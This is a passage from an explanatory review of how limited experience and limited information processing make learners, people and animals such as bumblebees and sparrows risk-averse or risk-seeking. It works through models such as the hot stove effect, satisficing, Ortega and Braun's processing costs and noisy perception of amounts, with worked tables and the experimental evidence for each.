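A learner can also misjudge a gamble simply because it hasn't seen a rare outcome. An event with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in seven independent draws with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. Rarer events take far more draws to find:

| Draws | Chance of missing a 10% event | Chance of missing a 5% event | Chance of missing a 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
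| 7 | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Suppose a risk-neutral learner can draw seven times from a gamble at no cost before choosing between the gamble and a sure 1. The gamble pays 16 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1.6. If the learner never draws a 16, the gamble looks worthless and the learner takes the sure 1. If the learner draws at least one 16, the sample average is at least 16/7, or about 2.3, and the learner gambles. About 48% of such learners therefore turn down a gamble that any risk-neutral maximiser who knew the odds would accept.

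The next gamble has a large loss in place of the prize. It pays 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 14 otherwise, so its mean is only 0.4. The 48% of learners who never see the loss believe the gamble always pays 2, so they choose it over the sure 1, though a single loss would have put them off.

The gamble with the rare prize has positive skew, and the one with the rare disaster has negative skew. Small samples therefore make learners avoid some good gambles with positive skew and accept some bad ones with negative skew. This happens even though the learner's average is unbiased, with an expected value of 1.6 for the gamble with the rare prize and 0.4 for the one with the rare disaster. Learners who miss the rare outcome are wrong in one direction and those who see it are wrong in the other, so their errors cancel on average.

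People's choices fit this pattern. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learn from experience consistently choose as if they gave too little weight to events with less than a 20% chance. *Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search* attributes this to small samples. In its example, an option pays 3.28 one time in ten and 0.88 otherwise, so someone who draws from it fewer than ten times may well conclude that it always pays 0.88. But missed events cannot be the whole explanation, because *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* found that participants took more risks when the rare outcome was the bad one, even after the analysis allowed for the average payoffs each participant had seen.

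A learner with a constant learning rate also relies on a small sample, however long it has been learning, because old payoffs keep losing weight. In the extreme case, with an alpha of 1, it remembers only the last payoff. Suppose such a learner takes whichever option looks better on 95% of trials and the other on 5%. Its alternative to each gamble below is a sure 0, and every gamble has a mean of 0:

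| Gamble | Share of risky choices if the learner sees every payoff | Share if it sees only the payoffs it receives |
|---|---|---|
| +9 with a 10% chance, otherwise −1 | 14% | 6% |
| −9 with a 10% chance, otherwise +1 | 86% | 34% |
| −99 with a 1% chance, otherwise +1 | 94% | 81% |

When the learner sees every payoff, it avoids the gamble with a rare prize and accepts both gambles with a rare disaster. When it sees only the payoffs it receives, each disaster keeps it away from the gamble for an average of 20 trials. This makes it cautious if disasters happen 10% of the time, but not if they happen 1% of the time. This is consistent with Denrell's 2007 finding that a risk-neutral learner can come to seek risk when a gamble has negative skew.

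The choice rule also matters. This learner waits equally long after a loss of 9 or 99, but a softmax learner waits longer after the larger loss. A softmax learner that sees only its own payoffs therefore never favours a gamble over a sure payoff with the same mean in the long run, whatever the gamble's skew.

### Comparing options round by round

More experience corrects the errors of a learner that averages, but it can strengthen the errors of a learner that counts wins. Wulff, Hills and Hertwig (2012), in *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays*, describe a round-wise strategy of this kind. As an algorithm, it goes:

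1. Draw a payoff from each option.
2. Give a point to the option with the higher payoff.
3. Repeat for several rounds, then choose the option with more points.

The rule ignores how much an option wins by. In the rare-prize example, the sure 1 beats the gamble in 90% of rounds. After seven rounds, the sure option is ahead 99.7% of the time, and its lead becomes more certain with further rounds. With the rare disaster, the gamble is ahead just as often. The rule therefore favours the sure option when the rare outcome is good and the gamble when it is bad. It is neutral between a sure 1 and an even gamble on 0 or 2, since each wins half the rounds.

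Longer rounds bring the rule closer to comparing averages. If the learner draws seven payoffs from each option before giving a point to the one with the higher average, the rare-prize gamble wins 52% of the rounds instead of 10%.

Whether people count wins or compare averages seems to depend on whether they will be paid for one draw or many. Wulff and colleagues let people sample freely from pairs of gambles in which the riskier one always had the higher mean. Some participants knew they would be paid from a hundred draws of a gamble they chose, and others from a single draw multiplied by a hundred. The hundred-draw group sampled more and chose the riskier gamble more often. They were also more likely to choose the option with the higher average in their own sample when the other option had the higher median, so the difference did not come only from the samples they saw. The evidence is weaker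 because the analysis excluded 42 of the 124 participants, mostly for unsystematic or extremely risk-seeking choices.

Wanting to come out ahead most of the time could also explain why Samuelson's colleague refused a single coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a hundred of them. His chance of coming out ahead would rise from 50% with one flip to almost 100% with a hundred.

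### Satisficing and win-stay, lose-shift

Simon's satisficing learner has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff it considers good enough. In a simple version for repeated choice, the learner tries its options in turn and keeps the first one whose payoff reaches that level. A win-stay, lose-shift learner never commits permanently. It repeats its last choice if the payoff was good enough and otherwise switches.

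Under both rules, a learner's attitude to risk depends mainly on whether the sure payoff meets its aspiration level. If it does, a learner using win-stay, lose-shift leaves the gamble after its first failure and never returns, because the sure option never disappoints. If it doesn't, the learner leaves the sure option after every single trial but stays with the gamble for as long as it wins. When the gamble wins with probability p, each stay lasts 1/(1 − p) trials on average. The long-run share of risky choices is therefore:

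share = 1 / (2 − p)

The learner chooses the gamble on more than half of trials for any p above zero. Suppose it wants 8 and can choose between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 12 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. It chooses the gamble on 53% of trials, although the gamble's mean payoff is only 1.2.

The table compares these rules on the two skewed gambles and an even one, each against a guaranteed payoff of 1. For win-stay, lose-shift, it shows the long-run share of trials on which a learner gambles. For the other rules, it shows the share of learners that end up choosing the gamble. The satisficing learners are equally likely to try either option first.

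| Rule | Rare prize (mean 1.6) | Even gamble on 0 or 2 (mean 1) | Rare disaster (mean 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral exact maximiser | 100% | indifferent | 0% |
| Average of seven draws | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Points after seven rounds | 0.3% | 50% | 99.7% |
| Satisficing, aspiration 1 | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Satisficing, aspiration 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, aspiration 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
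| Win-stay, lose-shift, aspiration 1.5 | 53% | 67% | 91% |

A satisficing learner avoids risk when its aspiration is modest and takes risks when the sure option cannot meet its aspiration. The bird that needed 10 units of food to survive the night gambled for the same reason when its sure option was 9, but its threshold came from biology. A satisficing learner's threshold may be arbitrary, which would make its attitude to risk arbitrary too.

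### Aspirations that adapt

An aspiration level that adjusts with experience can remove this arbitrariness. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) models an agent that always picks the gamble most likely to reach its target, and sets the target at the average of its past payoffs. Unlike the other learners in this section, the agent knows the odds of every gamble and learns only its target.

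Suppose it can choose between two gambles with normally distributed payoffs. Gamble A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and gamble B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. The agent's chance of reaching its target is:

| Target | Chance with A | Chance with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 69% | A |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | B |
| 6 | 16% | 50% | B |

An agent that starts with a target of 4 chooses A, the safer gamble. But A pays 5 on average, which raises the target, and once the target passes 4.67 the agent prefers B. Choosing B then raises the target towards 6, where B is still the better choice. The agent therefore settles on the gamble with the highest mean, as a risk-neutral agent would.

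DellaVigna and LiCalzi proved that an agent's choices become risk-neutral if the payoffs of every gamble are symmetric around their mean and can take any value, and if the agent always picks a gamble whose mean exceeds its target by some minimum amount when that target is clearly too low. Throughout, the agent remains cautious about gambles with means above its target and risk-seeking about those with means below it. The choices become risk-neutral only because its target reaches the right level.

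Skewed gambles can prevent this. In one of DellaVigna and LiCalzi's counterexamples, a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 otherwise, for a mean of 2. The alternative is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The agent takes the skewed gamble while its target is at most 1, but the payoffs soon raise the target above 1. The agent then switches to the normal gamble, which has a better chance of reaching the new target but brings the average payoff back down. It keeps switching between the two gambles forever, in longer and longer cycles.

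In another counterexample, the skewed gamble loses 1 with probability 0.9 and pays 10 otherwise, for a mean of 0.1. The agent settles on the normal gamble, which has a mean of 0. DellaVigna and LiCalzi call this choice risk-averse, but it isn't in the usual sense, since the normal gamble has both a lower mean and about six times the standard deviation. As with the round-wise rule, the agent gives up a better average to win more often. The normal gamble reaches the agent's target of 0 half the time, and the skewed gamble only one time in ten.

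### When simple rules beat optimisation

Many of these rules perform badly in the examples above, but Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can do better than optimisation when data are scarce. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment where the agent uses it, whether or not it follows from a general theory of choice.

His argument rests on the two ways in which an estimate can go wrong. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the samples a learner might have seen. Variance measures how much the estimate changes with the luck of the sample. If both are measured against the true value, the expected squared error is:

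expected squared error = bias² + variance

A flexible method that fits the data closely has little bias, but its variance is high when data are scarce. A rule that ignores some of the data has more bias but less variance, so it can be more accurate overall.

Imagine a learner that faces many gambles whose true means vary around 0 with a variance of 1. The payoffs of each gamble vary around its own mean with a variance of 4. The table gives the expected squared error of four ways to estimate a gamble's mean:

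| Payoffs seen | Plain average | Always guess 0 | Half the average | Bayesian who knows both variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

After one or two payoffs, a learner that ignores them is more accurate than one that averages them. Halving the average is better than using the plain average until the learner has seen twelve payoffs, and it doesn't require knowing the variances.

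The main objection is that the simple rules beat only a poor form of optimisation. The Bayesian rule multiplies the average by n/(n + 4), where n is the number of payoffs, and no other rule in the table is more accurate at any point. Halving the average works well after four payoffs because the Bayesian rule gives the same answer then. On this view, a good heuristic succeeds because it approximates the optimal method, and choosing the right heuristic still requires enough knowledge of the environment.

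Gigerenzer replies that real agents seldom know what the Bayesian in the table knows. If the Bayesian wrongly believed that the true means had a variance of 16, it would estimate each mean as 80% of the first payoff and have an expected squared error of 2.6, which is worse than guessing 0. Optimisation is best when the agent's assumptions are right, but a crude rule can be safer when they may be badly wrong. Judging either the rule or the assumptions requires some evidence about the environment.

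A more accurate estimate can still make a learner favour or avoid risk. Halving the average pulls every estimate towards 0. If the alternative is a sure payoff above 0, the learner will refuse some gambles it would have accepted on the plain average. If the alternative is a sure loss, it will accept some gambles it would have refused.

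## How do limits on attention and computation affect risk taking?

More experience would help most of the learners described so far. It would help much less if an agent already has the facts but must still work out what they imply, or must act on a rough impression of them. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave an extreme example. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to allow for such costs but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

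### A price on departing from the default

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) model an agent that starts with a default policy, the probabilities with which it would choose each action if it did no thinking. Moving away from the default takes processing, which the model penalises.

Three assumptions determine the form of the cost of narrowing down the possibilities. The cost depends only on how probable the result was, it is higher for less probable results, and the costs of successive steps add up. It is therefore proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability. For example, the cost of narrowing eight equally likely options down to one is three times that of narrowing two down to one.

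The agent chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximise its expected utility minus the cost of processing:

sum of p(a) × U(a) − (1/beta) × sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/default(a))

The second sum is the relative entropy of the policy from the default. It is zero if the agent keeps to the default and positive otherwise, and each unit carries a penalty of 1/beta.

To find the best policy, let Z be the sum of default(a) × exp(beta × U(a)) over all actions, and let p\*(a) = default(a) × exp(beta × U(a))/Z. The quantity to maximise can then be rewritten as:

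(1/beta) × log Z − (1/beta) × (relative entropy of p from p\*)

Only the second term depends on the agent's policy. Since relative entropy is never negative, the agent does best by choosing p = p\*, which makes it zero. The probability of each action is therefore proportional to default(a) × exp(beta × U(a)). If the default is uniform, this is the ordinary softmax rule, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out.

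Suppose the agent knows that the slot machine from the first section pays 6 on average, and the alternative is a sure 5. With a beta of 1 and an even default, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected payoff | Processing cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 5.50 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Choose the machine 73% of the time | 5.73 | 0.11 | 5.62 |
| Always choose the machine | 6.00 | 0.69 | 5.31 |

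The agent's choices vary because always finding the better option would cost more than it is worth. Variation is a saving on computation.

The default also affects how cautious the agent looks. The next table gives the share of risky choices for an agent with an even default and for one that would choose the machine only 10% of the time without thinking:

| Beta | Even default | Cautious default |
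|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

At a beta of 1, the second agent would look risk-averse to an observer, although it values the machine at its full mean of 6. With a bold default, it would look risk-seeking instead. Limits on processing therefore preserve whatever tendency the agent starts with. The source of that tendency is outside the model, but it could be past experience, including a run of bad luck.

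The way a modeller lists the options can also matter. Adding a second, identical sure payoff lowers the machine's share from 73% to 58% if the default is uniform over all three options, but has no effect if the default treats the two sure payoffs as one option.

### A certainty equivalent that penalises variance

The net value of the best policy is (1/beta) × log Z, or 5.62 in the example. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets this quantity as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility the agent would accept instead of making a later decision and doing the processing it requires.

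Ortega and Braun use the same formula for events the agent does not control. The odds of the gamble take the place of the default, and a separate parameter, lambda, takes the place of beta:

V = (1/lambda) × log E[exp(lambda × U)]

For a lambda close to zero, V is approximately the mean plus lambda × variance/2, and for a normally distributed gamble this is exact. A negative lambda therefore penalises variance. The slot machine pays 12 or 0, and its value changes with lambda as follows:

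| Lambda | Value of the machine |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.70 |
| 0 | 6.00 |
| −0.05 | 5.11 |
| −0.1 | 4.30 |
| −1 | 0.69 |
| Minus infinity | 0 |

With a lambda of −0.1, the agent prefers a sure 5 to a gamble with a 50% chance of winning. It behaves as though an opponent had lowered that chance to 23% and incurred a penalty for doing so. As lambda approaches negative infinity, the agent considers only the worst outcome.

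For gambles with normally distributed payoffs, this penalty has the same form as the one the hot stove effect produces in the long run, so researchers can't distinguish the two causes using long-run choices alone.

In Ortega and Braun's theory, a shortage of processing power does not make lambda negative, although they present risk sensitivity as a natural product of the theory. When processing is limited, the parameter for the agent's own actions is positive, which raises the value of a choice above the default's average. An agent with a lambda of zero would be risk-neutral about gambles however limited its processing was, apart from any caution in its default. The theory uses the same mathematics for limited processing and caution, but does not derive one from the other.

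### Noisy perception of amounts

In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) derive risk aversion from a limit on mental processing. They suggest that people often judge a gamble from an approximate sense of the amounts, much as they estimate the number of dots in a picture without counting. The errors in these estimates grow roughly in proportion to the number, so it is harder to tell 50 from 55 than 10 from 15.

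In their model, a person chooses between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with a known probability p and nothing otherwise. She perceives each amount as a noisy signal on a logarithmic scale:

signal = log(amount) + noise

She also knows roughly which amounts to expect. If the logarithms of these amounts are normally distributed, her best estimate on the log scale is a weighted average of the signal and the typical amount. The signal's weight is:

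w = variance of the log amounts / (variance of the log amounts + variance of the noise)

The same weight applies to X and C, and the typical amount cancels when she compares them. If the signals suggest that X is R times as large as C, her estimate of the ratio is Rʷ, which is closer to 1. She wants the highest expected wealth, so she takes the gamble when p × Rʷ is greater than 1, or equivalently when:

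R > (1/p)^(1/w)

The noise is equally likely to push R above or below the true ratio, so she takes the gamble half the time when the true X/C equals (1/p)^(1/w). For a 50% gamble and a weight of 0.8, this is 2^1.25, or about 2.38. A risk-neutral agent with perfect perception would need a ratio of 2, but a ratio of 2 looks like 1.74 to her, so the gamble seems worth 13% less than the sure amount.

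The ratio she requires depends on the chance of winning and the weight:

| Weight on the signal | 90% chance | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 2.16 | 12.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 2.38 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 4.00 | 100 |

The same noise makes her choices vary. If the standard deviation is 0.175 for the noise and 0.35 for the log amounts, the weight is 0.8, and she takes a fair 50% gamble about 24% of the time.

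The required ratio is the same at all modest stakes, so she would want about $11.89 to give up a sure $5 and about $1,189 to give up a sure $500. With a smooth concave utility of wealth, the premium instead becomes negligible relative to the stake as the stake shrinks, which is the source of Rabin's paradox.

But Rabin's own bets combine a gain with a loss, and the simplest version of the model does not explain why anyone refuses them. If people perceive gains and losses alike and expect similar amounts of each, the perceived amounts shrink equally, and an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 still looks favourable more than half the time. Khaw and colleagues show that the model can produce loss aversion if people expect gains and losses to be distributed differently, but they leave open whether those expectations are realistic.

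The model also implies that people become risk seeking when the payoffs are losses. At a weight of 0.8, a 50% chance of losing $10 looks less bad than a sure loss of $5, so the person usually gambles. The basic model assumes people perceive probabilities exactly, so it predicts strong caution about small chances of a large prize, though people often like such gambles. Khaw and colleagues account for this by assuming that people perceive probabilities imprecisely too.

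### The experiment

To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave each of 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices between a sure amount of money and a 58% chance of a larger amount. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times the sure amount. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage mental arithmetic, and repeated each choice in random order to measure how much the answers varied.

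The model predicts that the share of risky choices depends on the ratio of the two amounts and not on their size, and this was nearly true. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pooled data favoured one curve for all stakes over a separate curve for each sure amount by a factor of more than 400,000, although the curve for the highest stake was somewhat flatter than the others. With the same number of parameters, the model also fitted better than standard models that combine a concave utility function with random errors.

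The students whose choices were more random were generally also more risk-averse, as expected if the same noise caused both. A replication by Garcia and colleagues found the same correlation. They also measured how precisely each person compared numbers of dots, and this separate measure predicted both how random and how risk-averse that person's choices were.

The evidence on larger stakes is less favourable. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Holt and Laury in which risk aversion grew when the real prizes rose to hundreds of dollars. In a follow-up, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for a gamble, instead of having them choose between the gamble and a sure amount, and found that the size of the stake affected both the size and the sign of the risk premium. They still attribute this to noise,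 which leads people to perceive amounts as closer to a typical value, so small prizes look larger and large ones smaller. When a person perceives only one amount, there is no similar distortion of a second amount to cancel the effect.

### Do people make the same errors without risk?

If imprecise thinking causes risk aversion, similar errors should appear in equally complicated tasks that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors". The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25 for certain. People misvalued the mirrors in many of the same ways as the lotteries, often just as strongly. Those who made more of these errors with mirrors also made more with lotteries.

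Banki and colleagues (2025) dispute this in their re-analysis, *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*. They attribute the similarity to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions and may have been confused by the design. Oprea replied that Banki and colleagues' main claim depends on one of their own analytic decisions.

A larger set of experiments supports the critics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 74,000 decisions from over 4,000 people. Aversion to small risks was robust in the risky tasks, but the same pattern was much weaker in the matching riskless tasks when participants understood that no risk was involved. This is a problem for any theory in which people undervalue gambles only because they multiply or compare amounts badly.

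It does not refute Khaw and colleagues outright, because they accept that numerate adults can calculate exactly when they recognise a question as arithmetic, and people may recognise "10% of $25" as arithmetic more readily than a lottery. But this defence needs an independent way to tell whether a person is calculating or relying on an impression, because otherwise the theory could explain either result.

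### What each theory optimises

Several other theories also treat limited agents as optimal in some sense. They differ in what they optimise and what they take as fixed:

| Theory | What it optimises | What it takes as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Braun's rule | Choice probabilities | The default and the price of departing from it |
| Noisy perception | The response to a noisy signal | The noise and the expected range of amounts |
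| Rational inattention | Which information to take in, and how to act on it | Prior beliefs and the price of information |
| Bounded optimality | The agent's whole program | The machine it runs on and its environment |
| Resource-rational analysis | The mental strategy for a task | The mind's basic operations and their costs |

The economist Christopher Sims introduced rational inattention, which usually leads to the same choice rule as Ortega and Braun's. Its default is how often the agent chooses each option on average. The agent's own decisions about what to look at determine this default, whereas Ortega and Braun assume theirs.

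Suppose each slot machine has a mean payoff of either 6 or 4, the alternative is a sure 5, and the agent can use attention to check which kind a machine is. Beta is higher when checking takes less attention, and here it is 1. If only a quarter of machines are good, the agent never checks and never plays. Checking is worthwhile only if the average of exp(beta × the machine's advantage over the sure 5) is above 1, and here the average is 0.25 × e + 0.75/e = 0.96. The agent starts checking when more than 27% of machines are good, and it plays every time without checking when more than 73% are good. If beta is 3, these thresholds move to 5% and 95%. Inattention therefore favours whichever option is usually better, whether it is safe or risky.

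Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a goal for artificial intelligence in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. Its individual decisions need not be optimal, because a program that finds better moves may take too long to find them. They constructed agents that provably meet this standard and defined a weaker version that may be more practical. Neither version implies a particular attitude to risk, because the best program depends on the environment and the machine.

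The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which applies a similar idea to people. The researcher looks for the strategy that makes the best use of limited time and mental operations, then compares it with what people do. If people do worse than this strategy, the researcher revises the assumptions about their limits.

Savage's suspected paradox is a difficulty for all of these theories, because an agent that had to calculate how much to think would face a harder problem than the original one. Bounded optimality avoids this by leaving the optimisation to a designer. Ortega and Braun propose that the agent draws options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. Beta then acts like the number of draws. In one of their examples, an agent draws numbers from 1 to 10, with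 high numbers rare, and loses 0.02 per draw. It does best to stop after 35 draws. Their proposal explains how an agent could follow the rule without working it out, but something else, such as evolution or practice, must have set the number of draws to 35.

### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

A common objection is that a theorist who can choose the costs can make any behaviour look optimal. This is easy to prove for Ortega and Braun's rule. For any utilities U(a), any beta above zero and any choice probabilities p(a) that give every option some chance, the rule reproduces those probabilities exactly if the default is proportional to p(a) × exp(−beta × U(a)). For example, suppose an agent values the machine at 6 but takes the sure 5 on 90% of trials. At a beta of 1, this behaviour is optimal if the agent's default is to choose the machine 3.9% of the time.

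The objection applies when a model is fitted to one set of choices, but it is much weaker when the same parameters also predict another set. The costs have to stay the same when the problem changes. With the same default and beta, the agent must choose the machine 45% of the time if its mean payoff rises to 8, and if it doesn't, the explanation fails. A theorist can also measure the limit in a separate task, as Garcia and colleagues did with dots.

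Even a successful prediction would not show that a person's shortcut is the best available. It is hard to establish whether a shortcut is optimal given the effort thinking takes or is simply a bad heuristic, so Bernheim and colleagues call poor choices "improvable" rather than mistaken.

### Populations and games

When many agents interact, differences in their information-processing penalties can produce lasting differences in behaviour. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulate markets and other economic settings in which each agent has its own penalty for departing from its default. An agent with a very high penalty follows its default, while one with a penalty near zero is almost perfectly rational.

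Evans and Ganesh train one shared policy that receives each agent's penalty for processing information as an input, because training every agent separately would be slow. They draw the penalties from a normal distribution and adjust only its mean and spread to match real data, so a population of 100 agents needs two penalty parameters instead of 100. They report that their method predicts human decisions in controlled experiments much better than existing alternatives.

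The agents train with these limits because the best response to a limited opponent differs from the best response to a perfect one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has met only perfect opponents learns to mix all three moves equally and would never learn to play rock against someone who always plays scissors.

No known method efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium, the usual kind of equilibrium, in games generally. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, address this problem by giving the players human limits. Each player has a smoothed choice rule like softmax and is averse to risk from the environment and other players, though not from its own random choices. As in Ortega and Braun's formula with a negative lambda, each player acts as though an opponent could worsen the odds but would incur a penalty for doing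 so.

Mazumdar and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms can find an equilibrium efficiently when players have enough risk aversion and bounded rationality. The levels required do not depend on the game's payoffs, and neither feature alone guarantees this result. They also found parameter values within this range that reproduce people's average play in 13 experimental games to within 1%. This fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each player in a game has separately adjustable levels of risk aversion and bounded rationality. The model also assumes that players are risk-averse, so the work shows that risk aversion is useful for computing equilibria but does not explain why people have it.

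### Telling processing limits from limited experience

More feedback and more thinking time should affect these agents differently. The table compares the hot stove effect with two processing limits, for agents that otherwise value gambles at their mean:

| Change | Hot stove effect | Noisy perception of stated amounts | Costly processing with a cautious default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees forgone payoffs | Less caution | No direct effect | No direct effect |
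| It learns the true odds and believes them | Caution disappears | Caution remains | Caution remains |
| It has more time to think | No direct effect | Less caution, steadier choices | Less caution when the gamble is better |
| Gains become losses | Still cautious in the long run | Risk seeking | Depends on the default |
| All payoffs double | Larger premium relative to the stakes | Same premium relative to the stakes | Choices follow the better option more closely |

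Evidence on thinking capacity mostly fits the noise model. Khaw and colleagues cite four studies in which people chose more cautiously while doing something else, such as remembering a list of letters or numbers. A fifth study, by Olschewski and colleagues, found more random choices but only a small and statistically insignificant rise in risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues object that the fifth study measured risk aversion with a model that fits their own data poorly.

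The relation between randomness and caution is another test. Among softmax learners with the same learning rate, those that choose less randomly are more cautious in the long run. If noisy perception causes caution, those that choose more randomly should be more cautious, as Khaw and colleagues found. But they told their participants the odds, so the hot stove effect could not occur.

Experience can also influence how processing limits affect risk taking. A person has to learn which amounts are typical before she can weigh a noisy signal correctly, and a default may be a habit left over from earlier luck. An experimenter could separate the effects of limited experience and limited processing by varying both feedback and time pressure while the same people choose among gambles they must learn about. Showing forgone payoffs should reduce caution caused by the hot stove effect, even under time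 pressure. Extra time should reduce caution caused by noisy perception, even when people see only the payoffs they receive.

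## What do experiments with people and animals show?

Animals in risk experiments have to learn the odds from experience because researchers can't tell them. People can read the odds or learn them, so researchers can compare their choices about the same gamble with and without learning. Experiments with both animals and people support the idea that experience can make learners cautious, but some caution also appears where learning can't be the cause.

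### Bumblebees and constant flowers

Niv and colleagues' test of simulated bees followed experiments with living ones. Real (1991), in *Animal Choice Behavior and the Evolution of Cognitive Architecture*, describes an experiment in which bumblebees were released one at a time into a netted enclosure with 100 blue and 100 yellow cardboard flowers, and each made about 40 flower visits. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of diluted honey. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours averaged 2 microlitres per flower. The five bees made 84% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real swapped the contents of the two colours, they made 77% of their visits to yellow.

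To test whether the bees were only avoiding empty flowers, Real filled a third of the variable flowers with 5 microlitres and the rest with 0.5, which kept the mean at 2. The bees still preferred the constant colour, but made only 62% of their visits to it. We would expect this weaker preference if the bees disliked variance, because the variance had fallen from 8 to 4.5.

A higher mean could make up for variance. Real kept the yellow flowers at 0.5 microlitres of nectar and varied the nectar in the blue ones until bees visited both colours equally. On the best-fitting line, each extra microlitre of mean nectar offsets about 7 units of variance. The hot stove effect also produces a constant trade-off between mean and variance. But the straight line can only be approximate, because it implies that constant blue flowers would need nearly 1 microlitre to be as attractive as constant yellow flowers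 with 0.5.

Past luck had little influence on these bees' choices. They chose colours at random at the start of each trip, formed a preference during it, and changed that preference quickly after the colours were swapped. They also preferred the same colour as each other. Fast learners that keep sampling should behave this way.

Real's own explanation is that a bee takes longer to drain a fuller flower, so its rate of energy gain rises more slowly than the amount of nectar. Suppose flying to a flower and entering it takes 2 seconds, and drinking takes 1 second per microlitre. A flower with 2 microlitres yields 0.5 microlitres per second. A flower with 6 yields 0.75 and an empty one yields nothing, so the average rate for the variable colour is only 0.25.

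Over a whole trip, however, the two colours in this example are equally good, because a visit to either takes 4 seconds and yields 2 microlitres on average. The explanation works only if bees average the rate flower by flower, as Real's model assumes, instead of dividing total nectar by total time. Averaging flower by flower would make bees cautious even if they knew what every flower contained. The bees in these experiments never saw what the flowers they skipped contained, so the experiments can't separate this explanation from the hot stove effect.

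### Risk relative to the average

A wider set of animal experiments suggests that risk is better measured relative to the mean reward than by variance alone. *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (Weber, Shafir and Blais, 2004) describes Shafir's meta-analysis of experiments in which wasps, bees, fish and birds chose between a constant and a variable food reward with the same mean. The animals' choices depended much more closely on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, than on the variance.

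In the 49 experiments where animals had enough food, the fitted line predicts that they choose the constant reward 53% of the time when the coefficient of variation is near zero, and 63% of the time when it is 100%. The line accounts for a third of the differences between experiments. It predicts 67% and 64% for Real's two sets of flowers, which had coefficients of 141% and 106%. The 84% preference is therefore unusually strong, while 62% is typical.

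In eight experiments where animals had too little food to survive on, they favoured variable rewards more as the coefficient rose. The trend was in the direction the energy-budget rule predicts, but it was only marginally significant.

The softmax learner from the earlier sections does not fit this pattern if its beta is fixed, because its long-run share of risky choices depends on beta² × variance. If an animal instead judges differences relative to the average payoff, so that beta equals a constant k divided by the mean, this term becomes k² × variance/mean², which is k² times the squared coefficient of variation. Doubling every payoff would then no longer affect the animal's choices. Weber and colleagues also point out that associative learning models can produce sensitivity to the coefficient of variation.

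Noisy memory is another possible explanation. In scalar utility theory, the error in an animal's memory of an amount is proportional to the amount. The animal draws one remembered amount for each option and chooses the option with the larger one. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 30% of the amount, and the choice is between a constant 2 and an even chance of 1 or 3. The remembered value of 3 falls below the remembered value of 2 about 18% of the time, but the remembered value of 1 exceeds it only 7% of the time. The animal therefore picks the constant option 55% of the time. Seeing forgone payoffs would not remove this bias.

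Weber and colleagues also ran two experiments with people. When students learned about gambles by repeated sampling, their sensitivity to risk was strongly proportional to the coefficient of variation. Other participants saw the same gambles as pie charts and chose very differently. People seem to respond to risk more like other animals when they learn about it as those animals do, by repeated sampling.

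### Beginner's luck in sparrows

The clearest animal evidence that luck can produce lasting differences comes from house sparrows. In *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues (2013) let groups of sparrows search for millet seeds hidden under coloured sand. Yellow sand always hid one seed. Green sand hid about 80 seeds with probability 0.1 and none otherwise, so it averaged about eight.

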